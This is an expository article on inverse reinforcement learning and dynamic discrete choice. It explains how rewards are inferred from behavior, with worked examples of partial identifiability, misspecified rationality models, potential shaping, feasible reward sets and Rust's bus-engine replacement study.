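# What behavior reveals about a reward function, and the cost of assuming the wrong model of rationality

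## What it takes to infer a reward from behavior

Inverse reinforcement learning is the study of how to infer an agent's reward from its behavior. The reward is a number that scores each thing the agent might do, and it represents the agent's goal. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a known reward and looks for behavior that collects as much of it as possible. Economists study a closely related problem, dynamic discrete choice, in which they estimate what people value from their choices over time. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews both fields. The demonstrator is the agent whose behavior is observed, and the observer is the person or algorithm that infers the demonstrator's reward.

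How accurate an inferred reward must be depends on its purpose. An engineer who wants a car to handle like a skilled driver's can use a reward that differs from the driver's own, provided the car drives well. A biologist studying an animal, or anyone building a machine to serve a person's wishes, needs the reward to match what the demonstrator wants. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) distinguishes imitation from the study of preferences and focuses mainly on preferences.

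Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, posed what he called the easy goal inference problem. An observer has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a human would do after any sequence of observations, and must find a reasonable account of what that human wants. Christiano thought even this problem was wide open. The table includes the human's mistakes but doesn't identify them as mistakes. An observer who models the table perfectly can build a perfect mimic. To build something that pursues the human's goals better than the human does, the observer must also decide which entries to throw out, which requires an assumption about how goals turn into actions.

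### States, actions and values

The usual setting for the problem is a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state *s* and picks an action *a*. A transition function τ gives the probability of each next state *s′*, given *s* and *a*. "Markov" means that, once *s* and *a* are given, nothing earlier affects these probabilities. A reward function *R* assigns a number *R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) to every transition. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward one step later counts relative to the same reward now. A policy π describes the agent's behavior by giving the probability π(*a* | *s*) of each action in each state.

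An agent that moves through states $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$ by actions $a_0, a_1, a_2, \dots$ collects the return

$$G=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}).$$

The expected return of a policy, *J*(π), scores the policy as a whole. The value of a state under π is the return that the agent can expect from that state onward. The optimal Q-value, *Q*\*, scores a single action: it is the expected return of taking the action now and acting as well as possible ever after. It satisfies

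$$Q^{*}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\tau(s,a)}\Big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\max_{a'}Q^{*}(s',a')\Big].$$

An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action available next. *Q*\* appears on both sides of the equation, but for any given reward the equation has exactly one solution. A policy is optimal when, in every state, it takes only actions with the highest *Q*\*.

Many papers let the reward depend only on *s* and *a*. This loses no generality when the transition function is fixed, because averaging the reward over the possible next states leaves every policy's score unchanged. But the average is correct only for that transition function. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) keep *s′* in the definition because they also want to compare environments.

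To illustrate the definitions, suppose a traveler at a junction can go "short" or "long". Going short gives a reward of 1 and ends the trip. Going long gives a reward of 0 and leads to a second state with three exits, each of which gives a reward of 1.8 and ends the trip. All moves are deterministic, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. As in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022), a trip ends in a terminal state, which leads only back to itself and gives a reward of 0 forever. In this example, the traveler also has no choice of action there.

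At the second state, all three exits have an optimal Q-value of 1.8. At the junction, "short" has an optimal Q-value of 1. "Long" gives no immediate reward and a value of 1.8 one step later, so its optimal Q-value is 0 + 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.62, which is 0.62 higher than that of "short".

### Three models of how a goal produces behavior

Those action values were calculated from a known reward. An observer has to infer the reward from actions, which requires a behavior model, a function *f* that takes a reward function and returns the policy of an agent with that reward. Computing a policy from a reward also requires a discount factor and a transition function, so *f* includes assumptions about how rational the demonstrator is, how patient they are, and how their world works. Most algorithms in the field use one of three such functions.

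Under the optimality model the demonstrator makes no mistakes:

$$\pi(a\mid s)>0\quad\text{only if}\quad a\in\arg\max_{a'}Q^{*}(s,a').$$

The traveler always takes the long route. The three exits are equally good, so an optimal traveler could use one of them every time or split trips among all three in any proportion. Skalse and Abate handle such ties by considering only which actions an optimal policy takes, not how often it takes each. They see no reason to expect the exact split among equally good actions to carry information about the reward.

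People slip, lack information and have limited time to think, which is why researchers brought noise into the models. Boltzmann rationality makes better actions more likely without making them certain:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp\big(\beta\,Q^{*}(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\big(\beta\,Q^{*}(s,a')\big)}.$$

The rationality coefficient β sets how strongly the agent's choices depend on value. At β = 0 the agent picks at random, and as β grows without limit its behavior approaches optimality. (Skalse and Abate call β a temperature, while Skalse and colleagues call it an inverse temperature.) A Boltzmann-rational agent plans without accounting for its own future errors. The formula scores each action with *Q*\*, which assumes the agent will act optimally from the next step on, but the agent will be just as noisy at the next step as at this one.

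The maximum causal entropy model, or MCE, puts the randomness inside the agent's objective. The agent maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\Big(R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})+\alpha H\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big)\right],$$

where *H* is the Shannon entropy of the agent's choice in a state. Entropy is 0 when the agent always does the same thing there and highest when every action is equally likely. The weight α, a positive number, sets how much reward the agent will give up for variety. The policy that maximizes this objective is unique, and it has a form much like the Boltzmann one:

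$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp\big(Q^{S}(s,a)/\alpha\big)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\big(Q^{S}(s,a')/\alpha\big)},$$

$$Q^{S}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\tau(s,a)}\Big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\alpha\log\sum_{a'}\exp\big(Q^{S}(s',a')/\alpha\big)\Big].$$

The "soft" Q-value $Q^S$ differs from *Q*\* only in that *Q*\* counts just the best next action, while $Q^S$ uses the logarithm of a sum over all next actions, and this sum grows with the number of good ones. An MCE traveler, unlike a Boltzmann-rational one, therefore has a reason to head for the state with three exits beyond the 1.8 available there.

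Skalse and Abate illustrate why someone might behave this way with a passenger who can take a direct train or a route with several changes. The route with changes is slightly faster if every connection works and slower if one fails. A perfect planner might take it, but a person who expects to make occasional mistakes may well prefer a plan that tolerates them, and the entropy term roughly captures this preference. The example makes the model plausible but doesn't show that it is accurate. Skalse and Abate themselves cite 2021 work by Orsini and colleagues that found observable differences between human data and data generated from the standard assumptions.

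### Where the inferred reward can go wrong

Let *R*\* now be the demonstrator's true reward and *g* the process that really turns it into behavior. The observer sees the policy *g*(*R*\*), believes in a behavior model *f*, and settles on some reward *R*<sub>H</sub> that explains what it has seen:

$$f(R_H)=g(R^{*}).$$

Skalse and Abate use this equation as an abstract description of how every algorithm in the field behaves with unlimited data, whatever its internal workings.

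Before that limit, the observer may have too little data. Its estimate of how often the traveler goes long will be poor after ten trips and good after ten thousand. More data reduces this error only if the records are of the right kind, and often they are not. Steinhardt and Evans observe that internet services hold short snapshots of very many people and far fewer long records of a single person. A log may show a student reading course notes online most evenings but omit the exam, the pass and the internship that the reading was for. More snapshots of the same kind would not include those later events. Theorists avoid this whole difficulty by assuming that the observer knows the policy exactly, much as Christiano did with his table.

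Even then, two different rewards may produce exactly the same policy. If *f*(*R*<sub>1</sub>) = *f*(*R*<sub>2</sub>), no amount of behavior can distinguish *R*<sub>1</sub> from *R*<sub>2</sub>. For example, a traveler who gets a bonus for standing at the junction, whichever way she then goes, behaves just as she would without it. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) attributes this, for entropy-maximizing agents, to choice probabilities depending only on differences in value between the actions in a state. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the reward could be almost anything for actions the demonstrator never takes and states the demonstrator never visits. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that the problem lies in the model, so no estimator can solve it. Researchers call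 such a reward partially identifiable, and between 2021 and 2023 they worked out exactly which rewards cannot be told apart under each of the three models.

The remaining problem is that *f* may be wrong, in which case the behavior model is misspecified. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who walks to a café and finds it closed. An observer who assumes she knew the opening hours has to explain why she would walk to a closed café, and may conclude that she wanted a walk. The record of her actions was complete, but the false assumption in *f* about what she knew led to a false belief about what she likes. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, describes the same problem more generally: when a model omits something that shaped a choice, the learned reward can reflect the traveler's beliefs or constraints.

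Ambiguity depends on *f* alone, so an observer who accepts *f* can calculate it before seeing any data and report the full set of rewards that would fit. The observer can't detect misspecification this way. Even a perfect fit to the data is no evidence that *f* is right, because some reward fits perfectly whenever *f* could have produced the demonstrator's policy, and the noisy models can produce any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability. For an MCE agent with α = 1, *Efficient Inference* gives a reward that always fits, the logarithm of the observed choice probabilities.

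Accurate prediction is also weak evidence that a model has the right reward function. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of a person who spends 99 days on a boring task to get an important result on day 100. A model in which this person just enjoys boring tasks predicts the behavior correctly on 99% of days. A model that includes the real goal can be less accurate if it gets a few details wrong about how the task serves the goal. An algorithm that selects models only for predictive accuracy would then infer the wrong motive.

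The observer cannot avoid the risk by assuming nothing about *f*. Econometricians have met this problem in their own models, where assumptions such as utility maximization play the role of *f*. *True and Pseudo True Parameters* (2026) concludes that with no restriction on how wrong the model may be, the data provide no information about the quantity of interest. Any assumption the observer makes about *f* will also be somewhat wrong, since a complete account of how human preferences produce human behavior would, as Skalse and Abate remark, settle many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioral psychology. The practical question is how much an error in *f* distorts the inferred reward. Misspecification is a nuisance that better psychology can reduce if a mostly accurate behavior model yields a mostly accurate reward, but it may be insurmountable if a slight error in *f* can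 produce a large error in *R*<sub>H</sub>.

### When an inferred reward is close enough

Measuring that exchange rate requires a definition of error in a reward. Comparing the numbers directly does not work, because doubling every payment on the traveler's map changes the numbers but not the preferences they describe. Skalse and colleagues propose treating leftover ambiguity as harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in the application at hand. Skalse and Abate use two standards for a reward that someone intends to act on.

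The weaker standard requires *R*<sub>H</sub> and *R*\* to have the same optimal policies, so that they agree on the best actions in every state. The stronger standard requires them to order all policies the same way, so that whenever *R*\* scores one policy above another, *R*<sub>H</sub> does too. Rewards that order policies the same way always share their optimal policies. But in every environment except the most trivial, with one state and two actions, rewards can share their optimal policies and still order other policies differently.

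The two standards coincide in the two-route problem because the exits tie. A policy is better the more often it goes long, so any reward with the same optimal policies also ranks all the others in the same way. The standards can diverge if the exits differ. Suppose their true rewards are 1.8, 1.5 and 0.5, and the observer infers 1.8, 0.5 and 1.5. Going long and taking the first exit is optimal under both, so the inferred reward passes the weaker test. But going long and always taking the second exit is truly worth 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35, which is more than the 1 from going short, while the inferred reward values it at 0.45 and ranks it below going short.

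Whether an inferred reward must order all policies correctly or only have the right optimal policies depends on how it will be used. Someone who can compute an optimal policy doesn't need to know how the others compare. Real optimization usually stops short of the optimum, and then the reward has to rank imperfect policies correctly, which only the same ordering guarantees. The ordering standard may still be stricter than a given application needs, since it covers policies that nobody would consider. Both standards are also all-or-nothing. A reward that swaps two nearly equal policies fails the ordering standard, just as one that reverses the whole ranking does.

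## 1964 to 2000: assuming that the agent is optimal

Optimality is the oldest of the three behavior models, and control engineers used it to reason backward from behavior decades before inverse reinforcement learning was named. A control law sets a machine's input based on its current state, and a linear one makes the input proportional to that state. A designer ordinarily picks a cost and computes the law that minimizes it. Rudolf Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, started from the law instead and asked which costs, if any, it minimizes. He called this the Inverse Problem.

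One variable is enough to see how it works. Let a quantity *x* grow at a rate equal to its own size when left alone, like the excess heat in a runaway reaction, and let a controller push back with an input *u* = −*kx*. Any *k* above 1 brings *x* back to zero. Suppose the cost adds up *qx*² + *u*² over time, where *q* ≥ 0 sets how much a deviation matters relative to effort. The optimal *k* then satisfies

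$$k^{2}-2k=q.$$

An observer who measures *k* = 3 can conclude that *q* = 3. But *k* = 1.5 would require *q* = −0.75, which would reward deviation. A controller with *k* = 1.5 works but isn't optimal for any cost of this kind, so the assumption of optimality can be false. When the assumption is true, the observer gets a single answer here only by fixing the form of the cost beforehand, which leaves one number to find.

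### Which rewards make a policy optimal

Without such a restriction, the answer is rarely unique. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit the computer scientist Stuart Russell with observing in 1998 that even perfect information about optimal behavior doesn't identify the reward. Andrew Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described all the rewards that depend only on the current state and make a given policy optimal.

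The derivation takes three steps. Stack the rewards of all the states in a vector *r*. Let *P*<sub>\*</sub> be the matrix of next-state probabilities when the demonstrator takes her usual action in each state, and let *P*<sub>a</sub> be the same matrix for some other action *a*. The value of each state under the demonstrator's policy is its own reward plus the discounted value of wherever she goes next:

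$$v=r+\gamma P_{*}v\quad\Longrightarrow\quad v=(I-\gamma P_{*})^{-1}r.$$

The inverse always exists because γ is below 1. Next, the demonstrator's policy is optimal exactly when no other action leads, on average, to a better next state. The current state's reward is the same whatever she does, so it drops out of the comparison:

$$P_{*}v\succeq P_{a}v\quad\text{for every other action }a,$$

where ⪰ means that the inequality holds in every state. Substituting the first line into the second gives Ng and Russell's condition:

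$$(P_{*}-P_{a})(I-\gamma P_{*})^{-1}r\succeq 0.$$

The coefficients of *r* come from the environment and the observed policy, so the condition is a set of linear inequalities on the unknown rewards.

The zero reward satisfies all of these conditions because it makes both sides zero. Komanduru and Honorio (2019) point out in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that every other policy is also optimal under it. The same is true of any constant reward, because the rows of both matrices sum to 1 and the difference cancels. Sometimes no better reward exists. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025) warn in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* that an observer who treats someone's alternation between conflicting subgoals as one optimal policy will probably recover the zero reward.

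The traveler fits this form if each payment moves to the place that an action leads to. Call the rewards of these places *r*<sub>short</sub>, *r*<sub>second</sub> (the state with three exits) and *r*<sub>exit</sub>. If the traveler always goes long, the inequality at the junction reads

$$r_{\text{second}}+0.9\,r_{\text{exit}}\ge r_{\text{short}}.$$

Suppose the observer already knows that going short gives a reward of 1 and that the second state itself gives none. Then the exits must give at least 1/0.9, or about 1.11. At that value the two routes are equally good, and above it the long route is strictly better. The true value of 1.8 satisfies this bound, but so do 1.2 and 1,000, and observing ten thousand more trips by the long route would not narrow the range.

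### Two rules for picking one reward

Ng and Russell wanted an algorithm that returns a single reward, so they added a preference among the candidates. Their program maximizes

$$\sum_{s}\min_{a}\Big[(P_{*}-P_{a})(I-\gamma P_{*})^{-1}r\Big]_{s}-\lambda\lVert r\rVert_{1}$$

subject to the inequalities above and to a cap on the size of any reward. The first part is the margin: in each state, the gap between the demonstrator's action and the next best one. The second part is a penalty on the sum of the absolute rewards, which favors sparse solutions, in which most states have a reward of zero. The weight λ sets the balance between them.

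Suppose the observer applies these rules to the traveler, treats the three exits as equal, and caps rewards at 10. Raising the exits' reward by 1 adds 0.9 to the margin at the junction and 3λ to the penalty, since there are three exits. If λ is below 0.3, the program raises the reward to the cap and returns 10. If λ is above 0.3, it returns the lowest value that the inequality allows, 1.11. No value of λ makes it return 1.8. The observer chooses both λ and the cap without using the traveler's behavior.

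Ng and Russell called the rules "natural heuristics", and Komanduru and Honorio describe them as choices that make the solution unique. Zhu and colleagues let users choose any positive number for the cap, since it affects only the size of the nonzero rewards. Above a critical value of λ, the solution is the zero reward, so they suggest searching for a λ just below that value, which gives the simplest nontrivial reward. This is a reasonable way to choose a simple reward, but people's preferences need not be simple, and a demonstrator need not prefer her choice by a wide margin. A traveler who gains 0.01 by going long does so as reliably as one who gains 0.62.

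The margin is still useful in practice, because an observer usually has to estimate the transition probabilities from data, and a reward that makes the demonstrator's action only barely the best may no longer do so if the estimates are slightly off. Komanduru and Honorio show, for their own version of the program, that if some reward separates the demonstrator's actions from all others by a margin β, then a number of samples proportional to 1/β² is enough to find a reward that makes the observed policy optimal in the true environment. This guarantee is useful for imitation, but it doesn't cover whether the reward is the demonstrator's own.

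Zhu and colleagues tested the rules on a 16 × 16 grid in which moves went astray 10% of the time. Given the full optimal policy, the program found a reward with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to the true one, where 1 means identical up to scale and a random reward would score around 0. The optimal actions matched in 94% of the states. Since the constraints force the demonstrated policy to be optimal under the recovered reward, the remaining 6% are presumably ties. The rules therefore suited that grid's reward well, but an observer can't check this without knowing the true reward.

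### Potential shaping

A theorem from a year before Ng and Russell's paper explains much of this freedom. Designers of learning machines often add extra rewards as hints, to speed up learning, and risk teaching the machine to chase the hints. Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations*, asked which additions leave the optimal policy alone. They found that a designer can choose any function Φ of states, called a potential, and replace the reward with

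$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

The proof adds up the new rewards along any path:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\Big(R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})+\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\Big)=G+\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\Big(\gamma^{t+1}\Phi(s_{t+1})-\gamma^{t}\Phi(s_t)\Big)=G-\Phi(s_0).$$

The sum telescopes because the agent loses on leaving a state what it gained on entering it, with the same discount. After *n* steps only γ<sup>n</sup>Φ(*s*<sub>n</sub>) − Φ(*s*<sub>0</sub>) is left, and the first term goes to zero as *n* grows, provided Φ is bounded. Every path from a given starting state therefore has its return shifted by the same amount, −Φ(*s*<sub>0</sub>), so the ranking of policies doesn't change. The argument doesn't use the transition probabilities, so it holds under any dynamics.

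An observer of optimal behavior therefore can't tell whether the reward includes a hint that a designer could safely add, such as the bonus for standing at the junction. A more troublesome example sets Φ to 1.8 at the second state and 0 elsewhere. Going long now gives an immediate reward of 0 + 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.62, the exits give 1.8 − 1.8 = 0, and going short still gives 1. The traveler behaves the same whether she puts up with the road for the sake of the exits, as under the original reward, or enjoys the road and gets nothing from the exits, as under the new one. The bound of 1.11 doesn't rule out the new reward, because it applies only if the road itself gives no reward.

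Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. Any change other than potential shaping or multiplying all rewards by a positive number may produce a suboptimal policy, unless the designer knows more about the environment. Many such changes are still harmless in a particular environment. For example, raising the reward at the exits from 1.8 to 5 is not potential shaping, but the traveler still takes the long road. But if the long road reached the exits only 30% of the time and otherwise gave no reward, it would be worth 0.3 × 1.62 ≈ 0.49 under the old reward and 0.3 × 4.5 = 1.35 under the new one, and the best choice would switch from the short road to the long one.

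### Returning the whole set

Two decades later, Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, took the set of compatible rewards as the thing to study, whichever member an algorithm might go on to pick. The literature calls it the feasible set. Ng and Russell had defined it implicitly, by a test that each candidate must pass. Metelli and colleagues gave a formula that generates every member, for rewards on states and actions:

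$$r(s,a)=V(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\tau(s,a)}\big[V(s')\big]-\zeta(s,a)\,\mathbf{1}\big[\pi(a\mid s)=0\big].$$

Here *V* can be any function of states, and ζ any nonnegative function. The bracketed indicator is 1 for actions the demonstrator never takes and 0 for the rest. The first two terms are potential shaping with Φ = −*V*. The last term is a penalty on each untaken action, and we can infer from optimal behavior only that this penalty isn't negative. In the traveler example, if the rewards for "short" and "long" are fixed at 1 and 0, the reward for the exits is (1 + ζ)/0.9, where ζ is what she would lose by going short. A ζ of 0 gives the bound of 1.11, and the true ζ of 0.62 gives 1.8.

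Working with the set removes the arbitrary choice of λ and the cap, and if the demonstrator really is optimal, her own reward is certain to be somewhere inside. It also gives the observer a clear target for estimation. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, count two sets as ε-close if every reward in either one has a partner in the other that differs from it by at most ε anywhere. They studied tasks that last *H* steps, with *S* states and *A* actions, and let the observer try any action in any state at will. To get within ε of the true set with probability 1 − δ, the observer needs a number of samples on the order of

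$$\frac{H^{3}SA}{\epsilon^{2}}\Big(\log\frac{1}{\delta}+S\Big)$$

when the dynamics can change from step to step. Halving the error takes four times as many samples, and doubling the length of the task takes eight times as many. Sampling every state and action equally often achieves this up to logarithmic factors, so no cleverer scheme can do much better in the worst case. The samples go to learning how the environment works, since the bound applies even if the observer already knows the demonstrator's policy.

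The same paper shows that if rewards may depend only on states, the restriction Ng and Russell used, a tiny error in the estimated dynamics can greatly change the set of compatible rewards. Suppose the demonstrator picks the action that is very slightly more likely to lead to the first of two places. The observer concludes that she likes the first place at least as much as the second. If a small error in the estimate makes that action seem slightly more likely to lead to the second place, the observer concludes the reverse. On a scale from −1 to 1, the sets of rewards compatible with the true and estimated dynamics are at least 1 apart, however small the error. Letting rewards depend on actions avoids this jump, because a small change to the action's own reward can compensate for a small error. Requiring a minimum margin causes a similar problem, and in one of the paper's examples a slightly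 wrong estimate leaves no compatible reward.

The larger problem is that someone who wants to act on an inferred reward still has to choose one from the set, and Metelli and colleagues listed that choice among their open questions in 2023. According to *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024), no existing algorithm for estimating the set could handle large state spaces. *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) covers the case where the observer has only a fixed log and can't try out the actions missing from it. Such an observer can at best learn a smaller set that lies inside the true one and a larger set that contains it.

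By 2025 some of the same researchers were relaxing the yes-or-no test. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) instead grades each candidate reward by how close the demonstrator comes to the best possible return under it. If the exits gave a reward of 1, always going long would return 0.9 when 1 was possible, so that candidate would fall short by 0.1 instead of being rejected, as it was under the older test. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) starts from the risk that an algorithm picks a compatible reward that isn't the true one and then fails in use. The first version of that paper, *On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025), reports that the best reward to act on may lie outside the compatible set. A reward can work tolerably well whichever candidate is true without being a candidate itself, so an observer may choose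 to use a reward that they know misdescribes the demonstrator.

These inferences still assume that the demonstrator is optimal, so a single slip can change them. If the traveler takes the short route once in a thousand trips, an observer who assumes optimality must conclude that both routes are equally good, and the estimate for the exits changes from "at least 1.11" to exactly 1.11. Observed behavior is usually mixed in this way, but *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that an optimal policy almost always has one best action in each state.

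Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, still infer a set of compatible rewards but allow for mistakes. Their method uses several imperfect demonstrators, each with a declared limit on how far they fall short of optimal. Each limit becomes a linear constraint on the reward, and the set contains only the rewards that satisfy every constraint. Adding demonstrators can shrink the set but never enlarge it. One of the paper's two recovery guarantees requires no near-optimal demonstrator, provided that the demonstrators together cover enough of the environment.

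Mistakes of a known size can even give an upper bound on the exits' reward, which perfect behavior can't do here. Suppose a second traveler goes long on 90% of trips, and the observer knows that she loses at most 0.1 per trip on average through her mistakes. If the reward were very large, she would lose more than that by going short 10% of the time, so the reward can be at most about 2.22. Together with the first traveler's lower bound, this gives a range of 1.11 to 2.22. The upper bound depends on the declared limit on her losses. If the observer had set that limit at 0.05, when she really loses about 0.06, the range would have ended at 1.67 and excluded the true value of 1.8.

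## 1987 to 2010: assuming that choices are noisy

Economists encountered the problem of mixed behavior in the 1980s, and machine learning researchers did about twenty years later. Both groups turned to models that give every action some probability. Two of those models predict exactly the same behavior but explain its randomness differently, and the explanation affects what an observer should conclude about what the demonstrator wants.

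### Shocks that the observer cannot see

John Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, studied the decisions of Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Every month Zurcher decided whether to keep or replace each bus's engine. Replacing one cost about $8,000. Keeping an old one meant higher running costs and a greater risk of a breakdown, which would annoy passengers. There was no record of what Zurcher thought an annoyed passenger cost the company, so Rust tried to infer it from 8,156 monthly decisions about 104 buses. Like Kalman, he called this the "inverse" problem.

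If mileage is the only thing that matters, the best policy is to replace every engine when it reaches a certain mileage. Zurcher did not do this. He replaced some engines at about 82,000 miles and others at about 387,000. Analysts usually handled such a mismatch by computing the optimal rule and adding a random error to it. Rust considered this inconsistent, because the analyst first assumes that the agent optimizes and then assumes that he departs from the optimum at random.

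He instead modeled the randomness as part of the decision. Each option has a payoff that depends on mileage, plus a shock that Zurcher sees but the analyst doesn't. For example, a driver might report that a bus is running smoothly, or every bay in the workshop might be full. Zurcher always picks the better option given the shocks, but his choices look random to anyone who sees only the mileage. Economists call this kind of model a dynamic discrete choice model.

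Rust made two assumptions about the shocks so that he could compute the choice probabilities. The first was that, once the mileage is known, this month's shock gives no information about next month's. He admitted that this was a strong assumption, and a fault that lingers for several months would violate it. The second was that the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, which is shaped like a bell with a longer tail on the right.

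The Gumbel distribution is convenient because the largest of several Gumbel variables also has a Gumbel distribution. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, gives the short proof. Suppose the options have values $Q_1, Q_2, \dots$ and each gets its own shock. The probability that every total is below some number *x* is

$$\prod_i \exp\!\big(-e^{-(x-Q_i)}\big)=\exp\!\Big(-e^{-x}\sum_i e^{Q_i}\Big)=\exp\!\Big(-e^{-\left(x-\log\sum_i e^{Q_i}\right)}\Big).$$

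The right-hand side is the distribution of a single option with the value $\log\sum_i e^{Q_i}$. If the shocks average zero, this logarithm is therefore the agent's expected value in a state before it sees the shocks. Option $i$ turns out best with probability $e^{Q_i}/\sum_j e^{Q_j}$, which economists call the logit formula.

An agent who plans ahead uses this average for every state that might come next:

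$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\tau(s,a)}\Big[\log\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s',a')}\Big].$$

This is the soft Q-value of the MCE model with α = 1. Multiplying all the shocks by α gives the general case.

Suppose the traveler at the junction gets a fresh shock for every option on every trip. When she reaches the second state, she can take whichever of the three exits is best that day. The best of three such shocks averages ln 3, or about 1.10, so the second state is worth 1.8 + 1.10 = 2.90 to her. Going long is then worth 0.9 × 2.90 = 2.61, against 1 for going short, and she goes long with probability

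$$\frac{e^{2.61}}{e^{2.61}+e^{1}}\approx 0.833.$$

### What frequencies add

Randomness in choices makes more of the reward recoverable. Rust pointed out that without shocks, an analyst can learn about Zurcher's preferences only from the mileage at which he replaces engines. That single number can determine at most one parameter of his costs. With shocks, the analyst can estimate several parameters by comparing how often Zurcher replaces engines at each mileage.

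In 1993 the economists Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller showed how to work backward from choice probabilities to values. With Gumbel shocks, this only requires taking the logarithm of the logit formula for two actions and subtracting:

$$\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(a'\mid s)}=\frac{Q(s,a)-Q(s,a')}{\alpha}.$$

The traveler goes long five times as often as she goes short, and ln 5 is about 1.61, so going long must be 1.61 better. She uses the three exits equally often, so they must be equally good. If the observer knows, as before, that going short gives 1 and the road itself gives nothing, then the reward *x* at the exits satisfies 0.9(*x* + ln 3) − 1 = 1.61, which gives *x* = 1.8. If the traveler never varied, the observer could conclude only that the exits give at least 1.11.

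The formula also saves computing time. Rust had to solve Zurcher's whole decision problem again for every set of costs he tried, and evaluating each set took about four minutes on an IBM PC. Hotz and Miller avoided most of those solutions by estimating the choice probabilities directly from the data. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which Rust co-wrote, their method loses some precision because errors in the estimated probabilities carry over into the estimated rewards.

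An observer gets the extra information only if the demonstrator's choices vary often enough to be counted. If α were 0.1 instead of 1, the traveler would take the short route about once in 1,300 trips. Someone who watched 100 trips would probably never see that happen, and would learn little more than from watching an optimal traveler.

The inferred gap also depends on the assumed shape of the noise. If the shocks had a normal distribution with the same variance, going long 83.3% of the time would imply a gap of about 1.75 instead of 1.61. With only two options to compare, the observer can't determine from the frequencies alone which conversion to use. Rust's survey calls the Gumbel assumption restrictive and defends it mainly on the grounds that it makes computation much easier.

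### Fixing one payoff in every state

Choice frequencies reveal only the differences in value between actions in a state, not the absolute values. A state with three actions has three unknown rewards but only two independent differences, so the observer is one number short in every state. Rust (1994) showed that an analyst therefore cannot recover the rewards without further assumptions. In *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (2002), Magnac and Thesmar worked out exactly how much remains undetermined.

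The standard remedy is to assume that the reward of one action in each state is already known. Economists call this a normalization, and the chosen action is often called the anchor. Kang shows why it is enough when the observer also knows the transition function, the discount factor and α. Let $a_0$ be the anchor and let *V*(*s*) be the soft value of a state, α log Σ exp(*Q*/α). By the logit formula, the anchor's soft Q-value equals *V*(*s*) + α log π($a_0$ | *s*). It also equals the anchor's reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Setting the two equal gives

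$$V(s)=r(s,a_0)-\alpha\log\pi(a_0\mid s)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\tau(s,a_0)}\big[V(s')\big].$$

*V* is the only unknown in this equation, which has exactly one solution because γ is less than 1. Once the observer has solved for *V*, they can use the choice frequencies to compute the Q-value of every other action, then subtract the discounted value of the next state to get that action's reward.

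A wrong anchor gives a wrong result. Suppose the observer correctly sets the reward for going short to 1 but wrongly sets the reward at one exit to 0. The traveler uses all three exits equally, so the other two also come out at 0. The second state is then worth only ln 3, and the road itself has to give a reward of 1.62 to explain why she goes long so often. This is the same reward that potential shaping produced earlier, and it fits her behavior perfectly but doesn't match what she wants.

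Kang describes the anchor as a normalization that doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent, which is true in the sense that the model can still fit any pattern of choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* calls the assumption "far from innocuous", since a wrong anchor gives wrong rewards and possibly wrong predictions about new situations. The second point matters more to someone who wants to know the reward itself. Some anchors are easier to defend than others. In a study of serialized fiction readers described in the survey, Lee and colleagues fixed the payoff of quitting at zero because a reader who quits neither pays for nor reads anything further.

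Rust needed assumptions of this kind too. He set the running cost of a newly installed engine to zero, since only changes in cost affect what Zurcher does. He also assumed that the cost of replacement doesn't depend on the old engine's mileage, so it is a single number in every state. He estimated this number in units of the shocks, and the estimates can be converted into dollars using the actual price of a replacement.

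### The discount factor as an assumption

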